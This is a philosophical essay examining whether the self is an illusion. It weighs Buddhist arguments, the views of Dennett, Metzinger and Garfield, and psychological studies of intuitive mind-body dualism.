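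He thinks people come to believe in a self in a similar way. Maria remembers her childhood as something that happened to *her*, and her present experiences also seem to be hers. Without reflecting, she explains this by supposing that a lasting inner self owns them all. Her memories and experiences are real, but her explanation is mistaken.

By 2014, Albahari had come to think that there is both an illusion of self and a delusion, which is the belief that the illusion is accurate. She argued that the same cravings produce both, so they disappear together. Panaïoti replies that the delusion alone would explain the feeling of being a self, so a separate illusion is unnecessary. This argument is weak, because two effects of one cause can always occur together and still be distinct, as lightning and thunder are.

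Panaïoti considers a harder case, in which a cyclist is far more upset about her broken arm than about her wrecked bicycle. She seems to feel at once, before telling herself any story, that the arm is part of her. He answers with a traditional tale in which a boulder injures the Buddha's foot, and the Buddha feels terrible pain but no mental distress. The tale illustrates Panaïoti's view but gives little evidence about how people like the cyclist experience their injuries.

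Panaïoti calls belief in a self "a very normal delusion". One objection is that psychiatrists usually do not count a belief as a delusion if the person's whole community shares it, and almost everyone believes in a self. Panaïoti replies that researchers now question this condition. He also suggests that delusions may have many overlapping features without any one feature common to all. He argues that belief in a self is about oneself, lasts for years, resists evidence, comes from a faulty automatic inference, carries strong feelings, and leads to suffering and bad behavior.

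Panaïoti is right that a shared belief can be a delusion. If contaminated water made everyone in a town believe that the mayor was an impostor, and they went on believing it after checking his fingerprints, they would all be deluded. But most people have never heard a serious argument against the self, so they have not had to maintain their belief against any evidence. They may be more like the people who once assumed that the earth stood still, who were wrong but not deluded. Panaïoti also says that he designed his theory to cover the Buddhist diagnosis as well as psychiatric cases, so it is no surprise that belief in a self fits it.

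Panaïoti's best examples are people who accept the arguments against the self but do not change. The British philosopher Derek Parfit observed that people who reject a separate self usually go on thinking about their own deaths as if they had one, and admitted that he did too. Panaïoti regards this as extreme irrationality. A milder explanation is that these people are like a tourist who trembles on the glass floor of a tower although she knows it will hold. Nobody would call her deluded. If belief in a self is like this, it is better described as a matter of habit, as Siderits describes it, than as a delusion.

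### Dennett's fiction

Dennett calls the self a "center of narrative gravity". A chair's center of gravity is a point with no weight or color, and nobody will find it by taking the chair apart. But we can use it to predict when the chair will tip over. In Dennett's view, a self is a similar abstraction, the central character in the stories that a person tells about herself and that others tell about her.

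In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett imagines a computer that writes novels. It prints "Call me Gilbert" and goes on to tell Gilbert's life story. Gilbert is a fictional character, and no part of the computer is Gilbert. He then puts the computer in a robot with a camera, so that the story begins to follow what happens to the robot. When someone locks the robot in a closet, it calls for help, and when someone lets it out, it sends a thank-you note from Gilbert. People can now use the story to deal with the robot, but there is still no Gilbert inside. Dennett thinks human brains produce life stories in much the same way, without an inner self who makes them up.

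On this account, only the story's content is unreal, in the sense that the character is not an additional object in the world. The process is real, including the brain activity, the talking and the behavior that the story describes.

His two comparisons differ in how much room they leave for invention. A novelist can have Gilbert do anything, but the chair's center of gravity depends on how its mass is distributed. A life story is somewhere in between. Maria can leave a quarrel with her brother out of hers, but she can't change the fact that they quarreled. The more such facts constrain the story, the less it resembles a novel.

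Hood borrows Dennett's phrase "center of narrative gravity" and compares the self to the Kanizsa square, an illusion in which people see a square that isn't drawn. This is a stronger claim than Dennett's. Dennett treats the self as a useful abstraction, which misleads people only if they take it for a thing in the head. A process theorist could accept Dennett's account of the self as a character in our stories and say that the real self is the *storyteller*. Dennett would reply that many brain processes produce the story and none of them is in charge. That rules out a central author, but not necessarily a storyteller, since a whole human being can tell a story without an author inside her.

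### Metzinger's self-model

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger denies the self more bluntly. "No such things as selves exist in the world," he writes in *Being No One* (2003). He still accepts that people experience being someone, and he tries to explain where that experience comes from.

One of his examples is the rubber-hand illusion. An experimenter hides a woman's hand, puts a rubber hand in front of her, and strokes both at the same time. She suddenly feels that the rubber hand is hers. According to Struhl, Metzinger thinks she is experiencing the content of her brain's model of her, which now includes the rubber hand.

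Metzinger thinks the brain builds a model of the world and, within it, a model of the organism itself, including its body, mental states, past and future. The organism doesn't experience this self-model *as* a model. Metzinger calls such a model transparent, because the organism looks through it as we look through a clean window. Its contents therefore seem directly present, and the organism has the experience of being someone. He compares the brain to a flight simulator, though a trainee pilot, unlike the organism, can easily tell that she is in one.

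As Schmidt explains, Metzinger thinks the model stays hidden because the brain would otherwise use up all its resources. To represent itself as modeling itself, the brain would also have to represent *that* modeling, and so on without end. A transparent model avoids this problem and still gives the organism the information it needs.

Metzinger holds that the organism, the modeling process and the model itself, a complex brain state, are all real, but that the self the model seems to present is not. He grants that saying we "confuse" ourselves with the model is only a metaphor, because there is no self to be confused. Schmidt therefore treats Metzinger's theory as the main example of the hallucination model. Metzinger even calls all waking experience an "online hallucination", meaning that the brain produces it while sensory information continually adjusts it.

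Schmidt objects that this undermines Metzinger's own evidence. Neuroscientists learn about brains by looking at scans and instruments, and if everything they experience is a hallucination, they have no more reason to believe in brains than in selves. Metzinger could reply that a hallucination controlled by the senses can still be informative, as a pilot can land in fog by watching her instruments. But then the model of the self might be informative too. Being modeled by the brain does not make something unreal, since the brain also models the woman's real hand.

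To conclude that there is no self, Metzinger therefore needs to show that the model presents something no organism is, such as a separate inner owner. The philosopher Tim Bayne agrees that the brain generates a virtual self, but concludes that such selves are "as real as selves get".

Metzinger may not be describing a hallucination. By Schmidt's account, he thinks that when people refer to themselves, they ultimately refer to the physical organism. That sounds like an illusion, in which something real appears other than it is. Metzinger resists this description because he thinks "an organism is not a self". Someone who thinks that a living organism with such a model *is* a self could accept nearly everything he says about the brain and conclude that the self is real but misperceived.

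## Whether people take themselves to be soul-like selves

Metzinger and Garfield both assume that people seem to themselves to be something that no organism is. If they are wrong, the soul-like self may be like the ether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed in because they thought light needed something to travel through. Later physicists exposed no illusion when they gave up the ether, because nobody had ever seemed to see it.

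Garfield claims that people have the impression of being a soul-like self before any teaching, and that even people who deny having a soul have this impression. A poll showing that most people believe in souls would not settle whether this is true, since they may have learned that belief at church.

### Garfield's thought experiment

Garfield (2024), in *Losing Yourself*, tries to show that people take themselves to be soul-like selves with two thought experiments. He would like to have the sprinter Usain Bolt's body for 9.6 seconds, to find out how it feels to run that fast. He wants to be himself with Bolt's body rather than to be Bolt, because Bolt is already Bolt and Garfield gains nothing from that. He would also like to have the physicist Stephen Hawking's mind for long enough to understand relativity and quantum gravity, again while being himself.

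His argument has four steps:

1. You can imagine being yourself with someone else's body.
2. You can imagine being yourself with someone else's mind.
3. If you can imagine being yourself with a different body or mind, you do not take yourself to *be* your body or your mind.
4. So you take yourself to be a separate thing that has both, and that could exchange them like clothes.

Garfield's conclusion is about what people think they are, and people can think things that make no sense, so it does not matter to him whether anyone could really have Hawking's mind.

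Writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thompson calls the argument invalid because imagining something is different from believing it, especially when someone else tells you what to imagine. He adds that the exercise may create the belief that Garfield claims to find. Thompson suggests that people ordinarily experience themselves as agents busy with the world, and start to feel like a detached witness only when someone coaxes them into imagining themselves that way. To rule this out, Garfield would need an independently tested theory of how people habitually experience themselves, and he offers none. Thompson has used the same thought experiment himself, but only to illustrate what Buddhists mean by a self.

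Thompson's first objection counts against step 3. Someone who knows that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can still imagine a story in which the two meet, without secretly taking them to be two people.

There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4. You may be thinking of yourself as a mind when you imagine having Bolt's body, and as a human being who has become much better at physics when you imagine having Hawking's mind. Neither requires you to think of yourself as some third thing. Garfield also seems to keep much of his own mind in the Hawking case, since he wants to be there to enjoy understanding gravity. If all his memories and wishes were Hawking's, it is hard to say what he would be imagining.

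Garfield gives an example in an interview with Tricycle that makes the gap clearer. He imagines his mother visiting Smith College, where he teaches, and wanting to see the thing that *has* the buildings, the president and the courses, rather than any of these. Garfield would tell her that there is no such thing and that she has misunderstood what a college is. But a professor at Smith could wish that it had Oxford's buildings, and then that it had Oxford's faculty, without making her mistake. If these two wishes do not show a belief in a separate college, Garfield's two wishes do not show a belief in a separate self.

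People's reactions to such stories also depend on how one tells them. *Williams on the Self and the Future* (Ninan, 2021) discusses an observation that the British philosopher Bernard Williams made in 1970. Suppose a machine gives each of two strangers the other's memories and character. They seem to have swapped bodies, which suggests that a person goes wherever the mind goes. Now suppose someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but that he will first replace your memories and character with another person's. You will probably still be terrified, which suggests that a person stays with the body. I doubt that either reaction reveals a settled view of what we are.

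The remaining evidence is that people find it easy to think "I" without thinking of any particular body or character. We would expect this if Garfield were right, but we would also expect it on Thompson's account, so it only weakly supports either.

In the *Tricycle* interview, Garfield also concedes that people do not always treat themselves as selves, but fall into it "whenever we're called upon to think about who we are". He describes a soccer player who receives a pass, dodges a defender and passes the ball on. She is an agent throughout, but she isn't thinking of herself as a free agent who stands apart from the game. Thompson says something similar about ordinary experience, but the two disagree about what happens when someone asks the player who she is. Garfield thinks the question brings out an impression she was already disposed to have, whereas Thompson thinks it may produce a new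 one. Even an occasional impression could do harm, since people often think about who they are when they feel insulted or afraid.

### Inborn and learned views of the self

Buddhist philosophers knew that people can mistake a theory for an instinct, and they distinguished a *learned* view of the self from an *inborn* one. People get a learned view from scriptures, teachers or arguments. One example, from the Hindu scripture the *Bhagavad Gītā*, is that the self puts on new bodies as a person puts on new clothes. An inborn view needs no teaching. In *Introduction to the Middle Way*, Candrakīrti points out that animals have never conceived of a permanent, unborn self, although they evidently have some sense of "I".

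Garfield's story of the man who fears a snake and looks for an elephant comes from the same discussion. In Candrakīrti's verses, the elephant is the permanent self of the philosophers. Refuting it does not remove the inborn sense of "I", because that sense was never about a permanent self. In the interview, Garfield's snake is a core that owns body and mind and stays constant from birth to death, and his elephant can be any other idea of what we are, such as the idea that I am my body. His snake is therefore uncomfortably close to the permanent self that Candrakīrti's elephant represents.

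In Infinity Foundation's *Indian Buddhist Theories of Persons* (2006), the scholar James Duerlinger says that no Indian Buddhist school held that we naturally appear to ourselves as separate substances. We can see one color without seeing another, or see a color without hearing a sound, but we never appear to ourselves without a body or mental state appearing at the same time.

According to Duerlinger, these schools held that we appear to ourselves as wholes that we can identify apart from our parts. This appearance is false, since we can't pick out a table, for example, without its top and legs, although we can describe a leg without mentioning the table. Yet when Maria thinks about herself, she seems to know at once who she is, and only then to recognize an arm or a worry as hers. Accepting that she knows herself in this way gives her the false idea of "I", and accepting that the arm or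 worry is hers in this way gives her the false idea of "mine". Candrakīrti thought the root error was a subtler appearance, that we exist from our own side, whether or not anyone conceives of us as persons.

If Duerlinger is right, denying a soul-like self does not address the inborn illusion. Maria could be certain that she has no soul and still seem to herself to be identifiable apart from her parts. This appearance would be misleading even if she is a process, because a process is nothing apart from the activity it consists in. But it would not follow that the process is not a self.

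It is less clear that people are making an error. Maria can say "here" without knowing which town she is in, and nobody concludes that she thinks she is outside every town. She may likewise use "I" to refer to herself without first identifying any part of herself. She makes a mistake only if she infers from this that she does not depend on her parts.

Tsongkhapa insisted that one must find out exactly how the self appears before trying to refute it. He observed that to be sure a certain man is not in a room, you have to know who you are looking for. Later teachers in his tradition, the Geluk school of Tibetan Buddhism, tell students to watch how the "I" appears in moments of strong feeling, such as when someone falsely accuses them. Suppose a guard stops Maria outside a shop and calls her a thief. When she says "I didn't take anything!", she isn't thinking about her hands or her memories,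 and the "I" seems to stand on its own. This is a better test than Garfield's, because the feeling is real and nobody has to imagine having another person's mind. But the teachers also tell their students what to expect, so Thompson's worry about coaxing applies here too.

The *Khemaka Sutta* describes a sense of "I" with even less content. When some elder monks infer from Khemaka's answers to their questions that he must be fully liberated, he denies it and says that he still feels "I am". He explains that he does not feel that he is his body or his consciousness, or that he is something apart from them. He compares the feeling to the scent of a lotus, which we would attribute to the flower rather than to its petals or filaments.

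The discourse is scripture, so it is poor evidence of what people in general experience. But it describes a coherent possibility, that a sense of being someone can outlast every belief about what one is. A study of Tibetan monastics, who reject a lasting self but still fear death, suggests that people's feelings today can also fail to match such beliefs. Khemaka does not feel that he is a soul-like self, though, since he says that his feeling is not about anything apart from the aggregates. Buddhists regard the feeling as a conceit that he still has to overcome. Thompson could regard it as an accurate sense of being a subject, and the story does not rule that out.

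### Do people think that minds are separate from bodies?

Psychologists have tested a claim similar to Garfield's, *intuitive dualism*, the hypothesis that people by default take minds to be separable from bodies. To explain why people would think this, the psychologist Paul Bloom proposes that we understand objects and minds with two mental systems, which conflict. We expect objects to move only when something pushes them, but we think a hand reaches for a cup because its owner wants coffee. People may resolve the conflict by concluding that minds are not physical.

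One way to test this is to ask about the dead. Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues, in *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, questioned 10,195 adults in 24 countries, many of them students or members of online panels. The participants read about Bill, whose grandmother used to walk in the park with him every week and has now died. In one version, a doctor tells Bill that she is dead. In the other, a priest or other religious figure tells him that she is with God. Participants then answered six yes-or-no questions about her:

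| Question about the grandmother | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Does she still love Bill? | 59% |
| Does she still want to talk to him? | 42% |
| Does she still know his favorite food? | 42% |
| Can she still hear his voice? | 33% |
| Does she still have a functioning brain? | 11% |
| Can she still be hungry? | 5% |

People were clearly more willing to say that mental states continue. But in 19 of the 24 countries, the most common response was "no" to all six questions. The exceptions were China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore. The religious version also made "yes" answers about 10% more likely.

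Garfield's claim covers people who deny having souls, so participants who rejected an afterlife are especially relevant. About a quarter of the sample did so, and a little under a quarter of that group said that at least one of the grandmother's states continued. Some of them may have been speaking loosely, as mourners do when they say that a dead woman still loves her grandson. Participants also chose among pictures of two circles with varying overlap to show how separate they took their own minds and bodies to be. Their choices did not predict how differently they treated the grandmother's mental and bodily states, so the story may reveal little about how people think of themselves.

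Barrett and colleagues (2021) found something similar in six populations, including the Shuar of Ecuador. People there too were more likely to say that mental traits survive death, but in every population most participants gave mostly non-dualist answers. Shtulman (2022), in *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science*, cites this study to argue that people have to learn dualism. He adds that young children tend to say that everything stops at death, and come to believe in an afterlife only if their culture teaches it. Even people who believe in reincarnation trust birthmarks and scars more than similarities of personality when deciding who someone used to be. They would have little reason to do so if they thought the self changed bodies as a person changes clothes.

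Other evidence suggests that dualist thinking appears early. Chudek (2014) describes a study in which participants watched ambiguous animations that might show the mind of a character called Penny moving into another body. The full sample was 180 Canadian children and 80 children and adults from a remote Fijian island. When the animations included cues such as eyes, the share of answers that put Penny in the new body rose from 10% to 70%. The Fijians with the least formal schooling gave more of these answers, which is evidence against the view that dualism is a Western import. But spirits and ancestor gods are part of village life there, so the islanders could have learned dualism from their own culture.

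Adults also treat minds as special when they imagine an exact physical copy of someone. Across eight studies, Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, found that participants expected the copy to keep more of the original's physical properties than mental ones. *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions* (2026) reports that people thought a copied body was less likely to preserve thoughts than emotions and actions. On average, though, they thought a person's mental traits were more likely to persist in a copy of the body than after the body's destruction, which would be an odd view for someone who believes the mind is a separate thing that leaves the body at death.

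*Are You a Closet Dualist?* (Berent and Sansiveri, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can be dualists without knowing it. In the first of its five experiments, 32 American students saw words such as "hand", "belief" and "chair", and quickly decided whether each belonged to either of two categories on the screen. They sorted words into "body" faster when the other category was "object" than when it was "stuff", which covered things like water and sand. The other category made no difference for "mind". Later experiments used "solid" and "airy", and people were faster with "mind" when it was paired with "airy", even if they explicitly rejected dualism.

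These results support Garfield in one respect, since they show an implicit attitude that conflicts with what people say they believe. But they don't show that the attitude is inborn. Berent and Sansiveri say they did not test where it comes from, and students could have picked up the association from the way English speakers talk about minds.

In *How to tell a dualist?*, Berent proposes that some methods find dualism and others don't because dualism competes with another intuition, that living things have an innate essence hidden in their bodies. Either intuition can prevail in a particular case. This may be true, but it makes intuitive dualism hard to refute unless we can say beforehand which intuition will prevail in a given case.

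Someone who separates the mind from the brain may not be a dualist. *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs*, a 2013 study, asked people to rate 25 statements and found three clusters of answers. One was dualist, one treated mind and body as the same, and one was *emergentist*, meaning that mind and brain differ in kind but depend on each other. A person who gives emergentist answers could easily regard herself as a process.

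A larger limitation for the question of the self is that these studies test whether people think the *mind* is distinct from the *body*. A soul-like self is also distinct from the mind, and it owns and controls both. K. Mitch Hodge, who argued in 2008 that people are not natural dualists, separates the claim that mind and body are different substances from the claims that the mind is the soul and that the mind alone makes someone who he is. The experiments bear mainly on the first claim. A student who thinks of her mind as airy may believe that she *is* her mind, or that she is a human being who has one. In neither case does she take herself to be the separate owner Garfield describes. The studies also don't test whether people seem to themselves to be single, which is on Strawson's list of conditions, or in control, which he treats as optional.

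### Where people locate themselves, and who they are "deep down"

Other experiments address the "I" more directly. In *Windows to the Soul* (2012), Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom found that preschool children and adults judged objects near a person's eyes to be closer to her than objects near other parts of her body. Both groups did the same for an alien with eyes on its chest, so they were not just thinking of the head.

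Adrian Alsmith and Matthew Longo, in *Where Exactly Am I?* (2014), had adults direct a pointer at themselves. People mostly pointed to the upper face or the upper chest, depending on which the pointer reached first. This is some evidence against people having a strong impression of being one thing in one place. Neither experiment shows that people seem to themselves to be distinct from their bodies. If anything, people in both experiments picked out parts of their bodies when asked where they are, though a soul could have a location too. The experiments also didn't test ownership or persistence.

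Research on the *true self* concerns what someone is really like deep down, as opposed to how she happens to behave. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people see more of someone's true self in behavior they consider good than in behavior they consider bad. Observers with different moral values therefore disagree about which behavior reveals it. Later work found the same belief in a good true self in Russia, Singapore and Colombia. This true self consists of traits and motives, which belong to the mind. It may be hidden and slow to change, but it is not a separate thing that *has* those traits, so these findings don't give Garfield the support they might seem to.

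*The Essential Moral Self* (2014), by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, comes closer to testing Garfield's comparison with clothes. They told people about a man whose personality or abilities change after a brain transplant, and asked how much he was still the same person. To participants, losing his moral conscience seemed to change who he was more than losing his memories did. If people thought of minds as clothes, they should judge him to be the same person after any such change.

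"The same person" is ambiguous. Starmans and Bloom later objected that such ratings may only measure how *similar* someone is to his former self. A woman may say that her husband is not the same man since the war and still expect him, and nobody else, to remember their wedding. To test Garfield's claim, an experimenter would have to ask whether one and the same individual is still there after losing every trait he had. The experimenter would also have to find out whether people had any view about this before they were asked.

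## The arguments against a soul-like self

Even if everyone feels like a separate owner of a body and a mind, the feeling is an illusion only if there is no such owner. The oldest Buddhist arguments against such an owner come from the Buddha's talk to the five monks near Vārāṇasī, the Discourse on the Not-Self Characteristic (*Anattalakkhaṇa Sutta*).

### Control and change

The Buddha's questions about what is constant come partway through the talk. Before them, in Ñanamoli's translation of the *Anatta-lakkhana Sutta*, he argues from control. If the body were self, he says, it would not "lead to affliction", and a person could decide what it should be like. He says the same of feeling, perception, dispositions and consciousness. The argument is roughly this:

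1. If something were my self, it would be the way I want it to be, and it would not make me suffer.
2. My body is often not the way I want it to be, and it makes me suffer. The same goes for the four mental aggregates.
3. So none of the five aggregates is my self.

The second premise is true. Maria can't order a toothache to stop or decide to find a dull film exciting. She can raise her arm or look away from the screen, but this control is only partial, and the first premise requires a self to obey completely.

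It is hard to see why a self should have to do that. If the self is what controls the body, the body's failure to obey shows at most that the body isn't the controller. In *The ātman and its negation*, Wynne (2011), a scholar of early Buddhism, also finds it unclear why control would make something a self. He notes that, apart from the two Pāli discourses that record the talk itself, only one other uses this argument. He adds that the Buddha is arguing against the idea that the aggregates *are* the self, not the idea that a self controls them from within. Someone who believes in an inner controller can therefore accept the whole argument and say that the controller has only limited control over the body.

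Vasubandhu, a Buddhist philosopher of the fourth or fifth century CE, also used our lack of control over our thoughts to argue against a self that directs them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu*, he asked his Hindu opponents why thoughts arise in such disorder if an independent self directs them. They answered that the mind has a momentum of its own, and that the self has to learn to "yoke" it, which is the literal meaning of *yoga*. Vasubandhu replied that if the mind produces its own wandering, we have no reason to think that moments of concentration come from somewhere else. This makes a controlling self unnecessary, but it doesn't show that there is none, because a self could have only partial control over the mind.

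The Buddha's questions about constancy give a second argument:

1. Every aggregate is impermanent.
2. Whatever is impermanent is painful.
3. It is not fitting to regard something impermanent, painful and subject to change as "mine", "I" or "my self".
4. So it is not fitting to regard any aggregate in this way.

The second premise is false if "painful" has its ordinary meaning, since a pleasant afternoon is also impermanent. Wynne reads the Pāli word *dukkha* here in the weaker sense of "unsatisfactory", because a person who looks for something lasting in the aggregates will not find it.

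The third premise is more controversial. According to Wynne, the Pāli scholar K. R. Norman thought the monks could answer "no" only because they already knew that a self is by definition permanent and happy, as the Upaniṣads teach. Wynne thinks the Buddha borrowed the Upaniṣadic idea to ask whether anything in experience is what a person really is. On both readings, the argument assumes that what I really am cannot be something that changes, and it gives no reason for someone who thinks that selves change to accept this.

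In *The Limits of Description*, the American monk Thanissaro Bhikkhu offers a reason that does not depend on a definition. He is discussing another discourse, in which the Buddha says that the eye cannot be the self because we can see it arise and pass away. Thanissaro argues that nothing can watch itself arise, because it would have to exist beforehand, or watch itself end, because it would have to still exist afterward. So whatever we observe arising and passing away must be something other than ourselves.

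I don't think Thanissaro's argument works. Maria knows that she was born, although she wasn't there beforehand to see it. And if she is a series of events, later events in the series can register that earlier ones have ended. The argument shows only that nothing can witness the whole of its own beginning and end.

### From "none of these" to "nothing"

Suppose the Buddha's arguments do show that no aggregate is a self. To conclude that there is no self at all, we need two more premises:

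- The aggregates taken together are not a self.
- A person has nothing in or behind her apart from the aggregates.

In *Enacting the self*, MacKenzie (2009) presents two good reasons Buddhists have for denying that the aggregates together are a soul-like self. First, philosophers introduced the self to explain why a person stays the same over time. The aggregates together are just the ordinary person, so a self identical to them would explain nothing. Second, Buddhists deny that a whole could be the independent owner and controller of its own parts.

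The premise that there is nothing to a person beyond the five aggregates is much harder to defend. An inspector who searches all five rooms of a house without finding its owner cannot conclude that the house has no owner. As Wynne points out, when a monk says of each aggregate "I am not this", his "I" could refer to a subject he cannot observe.

The Buddha comes closest to ruling this out in the discourse called the *Mahānidāna Sutta*. He considers one person who says that his self is beyond feeling and experience, and another who says that his self is different from feeling but *has* feelings. He asks whether anyone could think "I am" if there were no feeling at all. His disciple Ānanda says no, and the Buddha concludes that it is not suitable to regard either as one's self.

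Wynne traces this exchange to an older dialogue in the *Chāndogya Upaniṣad*, where the god Indra asks the creator Prajāpati about the true self. Prajāpati says it is the person in dreamless sleep. Indra objects that such a person does not even know himself and might as well be annihilated, and he sees "nothing beneficial in this". Prajāpati's final answer is that the self is the inner perceiver, who uses the eyes to see and the mind to think. The Upaniṣad accepts this answer, but the Buddha rejects it too.

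His argument shows that thoughts about "I" depend on experience, but not that whoever has these thoughts depends on it too. Maria still exists under anesthesia, even though she can't think "I am" then.

The Vaiśeṣika, a Hindu school closely allied with Nyāya, accepted that a self could exist without any experience, and this view is not contradictory. Sinha (2017), in *The metaphysics of self in Praśastapāda's differential naturalism*, explains that for the sixth-century philosopher Praśastapāda, a self is conscious only while it has a body. Once liberated from rebirth, it has neither a body nor a mental life.

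### Did the Buddha mean to deny the self?

The step from "not-self" to "no self" is also a problem for historians. Buddhists have denied the self for more than two thousand years, yet Wynne finds that perhaps only one Pāli discourse, the *Vajirā Sutta*, does so explicitly. In it the nun Vajirā tells the tempter Māra that "No being is found here", only a heap of parts that people call a "being", just as they call an assembly of parts a "chariot". Wynne says that virtually none of the long discourses contain anything like this.

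Thanissaro thinks the Buddha never taught that there is no self. In *The Not-self Strategy*, he argues that "self" and "not-self" are perceptions, which people should use when they help to end suffering and drop afterwards. Tricycle's *Did the Buddha Really Teach That There Is No Self?* (2026) gives his everyday example. When other children beat up a boy's little sister, she is *his* sister and he runs to protect her. Once they are home and she won't give back his toy trucks, she becomes "the other". Everyone changes what they count as self in this way all the time, and the Buddha asks his students to do so more deliberately. At first they should identify with their efforts on the path and disown whatever distracts them. At the end they let go of everything, including the perception of not-self.

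Thanissaro's main evidence is the Buddha's silence when Vacchagotta asked whether there is a self. Most interpreters who think the Buddha denied the self say he stayed silent to avoid confusing Vacchagotta. Thanissaro replies that the Buddha could have told Ānanda the truth as soon as Vacchagotta had left, but didn't. In another discourse, the Buddha tells his monks not to pay attention to the questions "Do I exist?" and "Do I not exist?", whoever asks them. He says these questions lead to a thicket of views, including "I have no self" as well as "I have a self".

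In *Anattā as Strategy and Ontology*, Bodhi, also a monk and a translator of the discourses, agrees that the teaching is a strategy but thinks it frees people *because* it corrects an "ontological error", a mistake about what exists. According to Thanissaro, Bodhi reasons that a self would have to be a permanent essence, but we consist of changing elements, so there is no self.

Thanissaro denies that a self would have to be permanent. He counts twelve views of the self in the *Mahānidāna Sutta*'s classification, only two of which describe it as unchanging. The annihilationists of the Buddha's time believed in a self that perishes at death. If the harmful belief were belief in a permanent self, they would already have been free of it, yet the Buddha condemned their view. Thanissaro adds that people who identify with a body they know will die may cling to it harder than people who expect to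 survive death.

This is a good objection to Bodhi's definition. It suggests that the Buddha did not want people to identify with changing things either. But something can exist without being worth identifying with. For example, a doctor can advise a patient to stop identifying with her job without denying that she has one.

Thanissaro's own position is less stable than it looks. He insists that the Buddha never taught useful fictions, so it must be true that the aggregates are not-self. If it is also true that a person consists of nothing else, then there is no self, whether or not believing this is helpful. Thanissaro answers that on the verge of awakening, the concepts of existence and nonexistence no longer occur to the meditator. That may be so, but the question of whether there is a self can still have an answer after the meditator stops thinking about it.

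The Buddha's explanation to Ānanda slightly favors Bodhi. In *To Ānanda*, he says that affirming a self would not fit with the knowledge that "all phenomena are not-self", which sounds like a reason for thinking that there is no self. He says he did not tell Vacchagotta "there is no self" because Vacchagotta would have wondered, "Does the self I used to have now not exist?" That would have been a misunderstanding, because someone who denies the self does not think he ever had one.

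Modern scholars have argued for about a century over whether the Buddha denied that there is an unchanging self. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaline Horner thought that some passages support an unchanging self that witnesses experience, and Kamaleswar Bhattacharya argued that the Buddha mostly denied only that the aggregates are the self. Albahari sides with Thanissaro in treating the teaching as a practical strategy. Peter Harvey and Steven Collins hold the prevailing view, that the Buddha did deny such a self. Harvey takes the "self which witnesses" to be something like conscience. Collins points out that the discourses deny both that consciousness is the self and that we can speak of a self apart from experience, which leaves little room for a self.

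Wynne agrees that the *Mahānidāna Sutta* seems to leave no room for a self, but he asks why the Buddha doesn't say so. A wish to avoid idle speculation doesn't fully explain this, since if belief in a self causes suffering, it would be useful to hear that there isn't one. Wynne suggests that early Buddhists thought the notion of existence depends on human ways of thinking. If so, they would have avoided saying "the self does not exist" because that statement is meant to describe how things are apart from those ways of thinking.

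I think Harvey and Collins are probably right about what the discourses suggest. But a philosopher who wants to show that there is no self can't rely on hints and has to argue that there is nothing apart from the aggregates, as Vasubandhu tried to do.

### Perception, inference and looking within

Vasubandhu's argument opens a chapter called "The Refutation of the Person", most of which is a dispute with fellow Buddhists known as Personalists. It goes like this:

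1. We know what is real either by perceiving it or by inferring it.
2. We perceive colors, sounds, smells, tastes, things we touch, mental objects such as images, and the mind itself. We do not perceive a self.
3. No valid inference leads to a self.
4. So there is no self.

Vasubandhu compares the self with the sense faculties, which we also do not perceive but can validly infer. If a blind man and a sighted man stand in front of the same painting in the same light, only the sighted man sees it, so we can infer that he has a faculty the blind man lacks. We cannot infer a soul in this way, because nobody has ever compared two people who were alike in body and mind except that only one of them had a soul. As MacKenzie points out, everything we observe about people would be the same if they all shared a single soul, or if each of them got a new one every moment.

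Vasubandhu's conclusion is still too strong. A thousand years ago, nobody could perceive or infer the moons of Jupiter, but they existed. His argument supports only the weaker conclusion that we have no good reason to believe in a soul-like self. MacKenzie reads it this way, as shifting the burden of proof to those who believe in such a self. If bodily and mental events can explain memory and everything else about us, adding a soul only makes the theory more complicated.

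Hume's failed search for a self within himself gives another argument. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he reports that whenever he looks into what he calls himself, he finds some particular perception, such as heat, cold, love, hatred, pain or pleasure. He never catches himself without a perception, and never observes anything *but* the perception. He concludes that people are bundles of perceptions in constant flux. His reasoning depends on two claims:

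1. If I had a simple, lasting self, I would find it when I looked within.
2. When I look within, I find only perceptions.

The obvious objection to the first claim is that not finding something is evidence against it only if we would expect to find it. Maria can look in her fridge and conclude that there is no milk in it, but she can't rule out bacteria, which are too small to see. If the self is what does the looking, we may have no reason to expect it among the things it looks at. Yājñavalkya, the Upaniṣadic sage, calls the self an "unseen seer", so he would have expected Hume not to find it.

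This defends the self against Hume's argument, but if nobody could ever observe a self, introspection can neither refute nor support its existence. People who believe in a self need some other reason, and Nyāya and Vaiśeṣika philosophers thought they had several.

### The case for a lasting perceiver

One of Praśastapāda's arguments starts from the fact that the senses work together. When Maria sees a lemon, she remembers how sour lemons are, and her mouth waters. Neither sight nor taste detects both the lemon's appearance and its sourness, so Praśastapāda concludes that there must be one perceiver behind both senses, like a spectator inside a house looking out of two windows.

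He is right that something has to connect the sight with the taste, but it need not be a spectator. Two guards who watch different sides of a building can warn each other by radio without a third guard who watches both sides. Vasubandhu says that a memory is just a later event in a causal series, shaped by an earlier one. Maria once tasted a lemon, the experience left a trace, and the sight of a lemon now activates that trace.

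Nyāya and Vaiśeṣika philosophers can reply that this makes it mysterious why people remember only their own experiences. Śrīdhara, a tenth-century Vaiśeṣika philosopher whom MacKenzie quotes, imagines a Buddhist answering that a son does not remember what his father experienced because their thoughts are not causally connected. This answer is false as it stands, because a father's experiences can affect his son's thoughts. If a father tells his son about a flood he survived, his experience causes the son to picture the flood, but the son does not remember it.

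MacKenzie says Buddhists can respond that the events in one person's life are connected much more densely to each other than to events in other people's lives, in ways that support stable abilities such as perceiving and moving. They also hold that there is ultimately no single correct way to divide events into streams. This answer is vague, but a soul doesn't explain much more. Most Indian philosophers thought that the same self lives many lives, yet hardly anyone remembers an earlier one, so having the same self is not enough for memory. Praśastapāda himself says that the self carries "cognitive imprints", and it is unclear what the self adds to these imprints.

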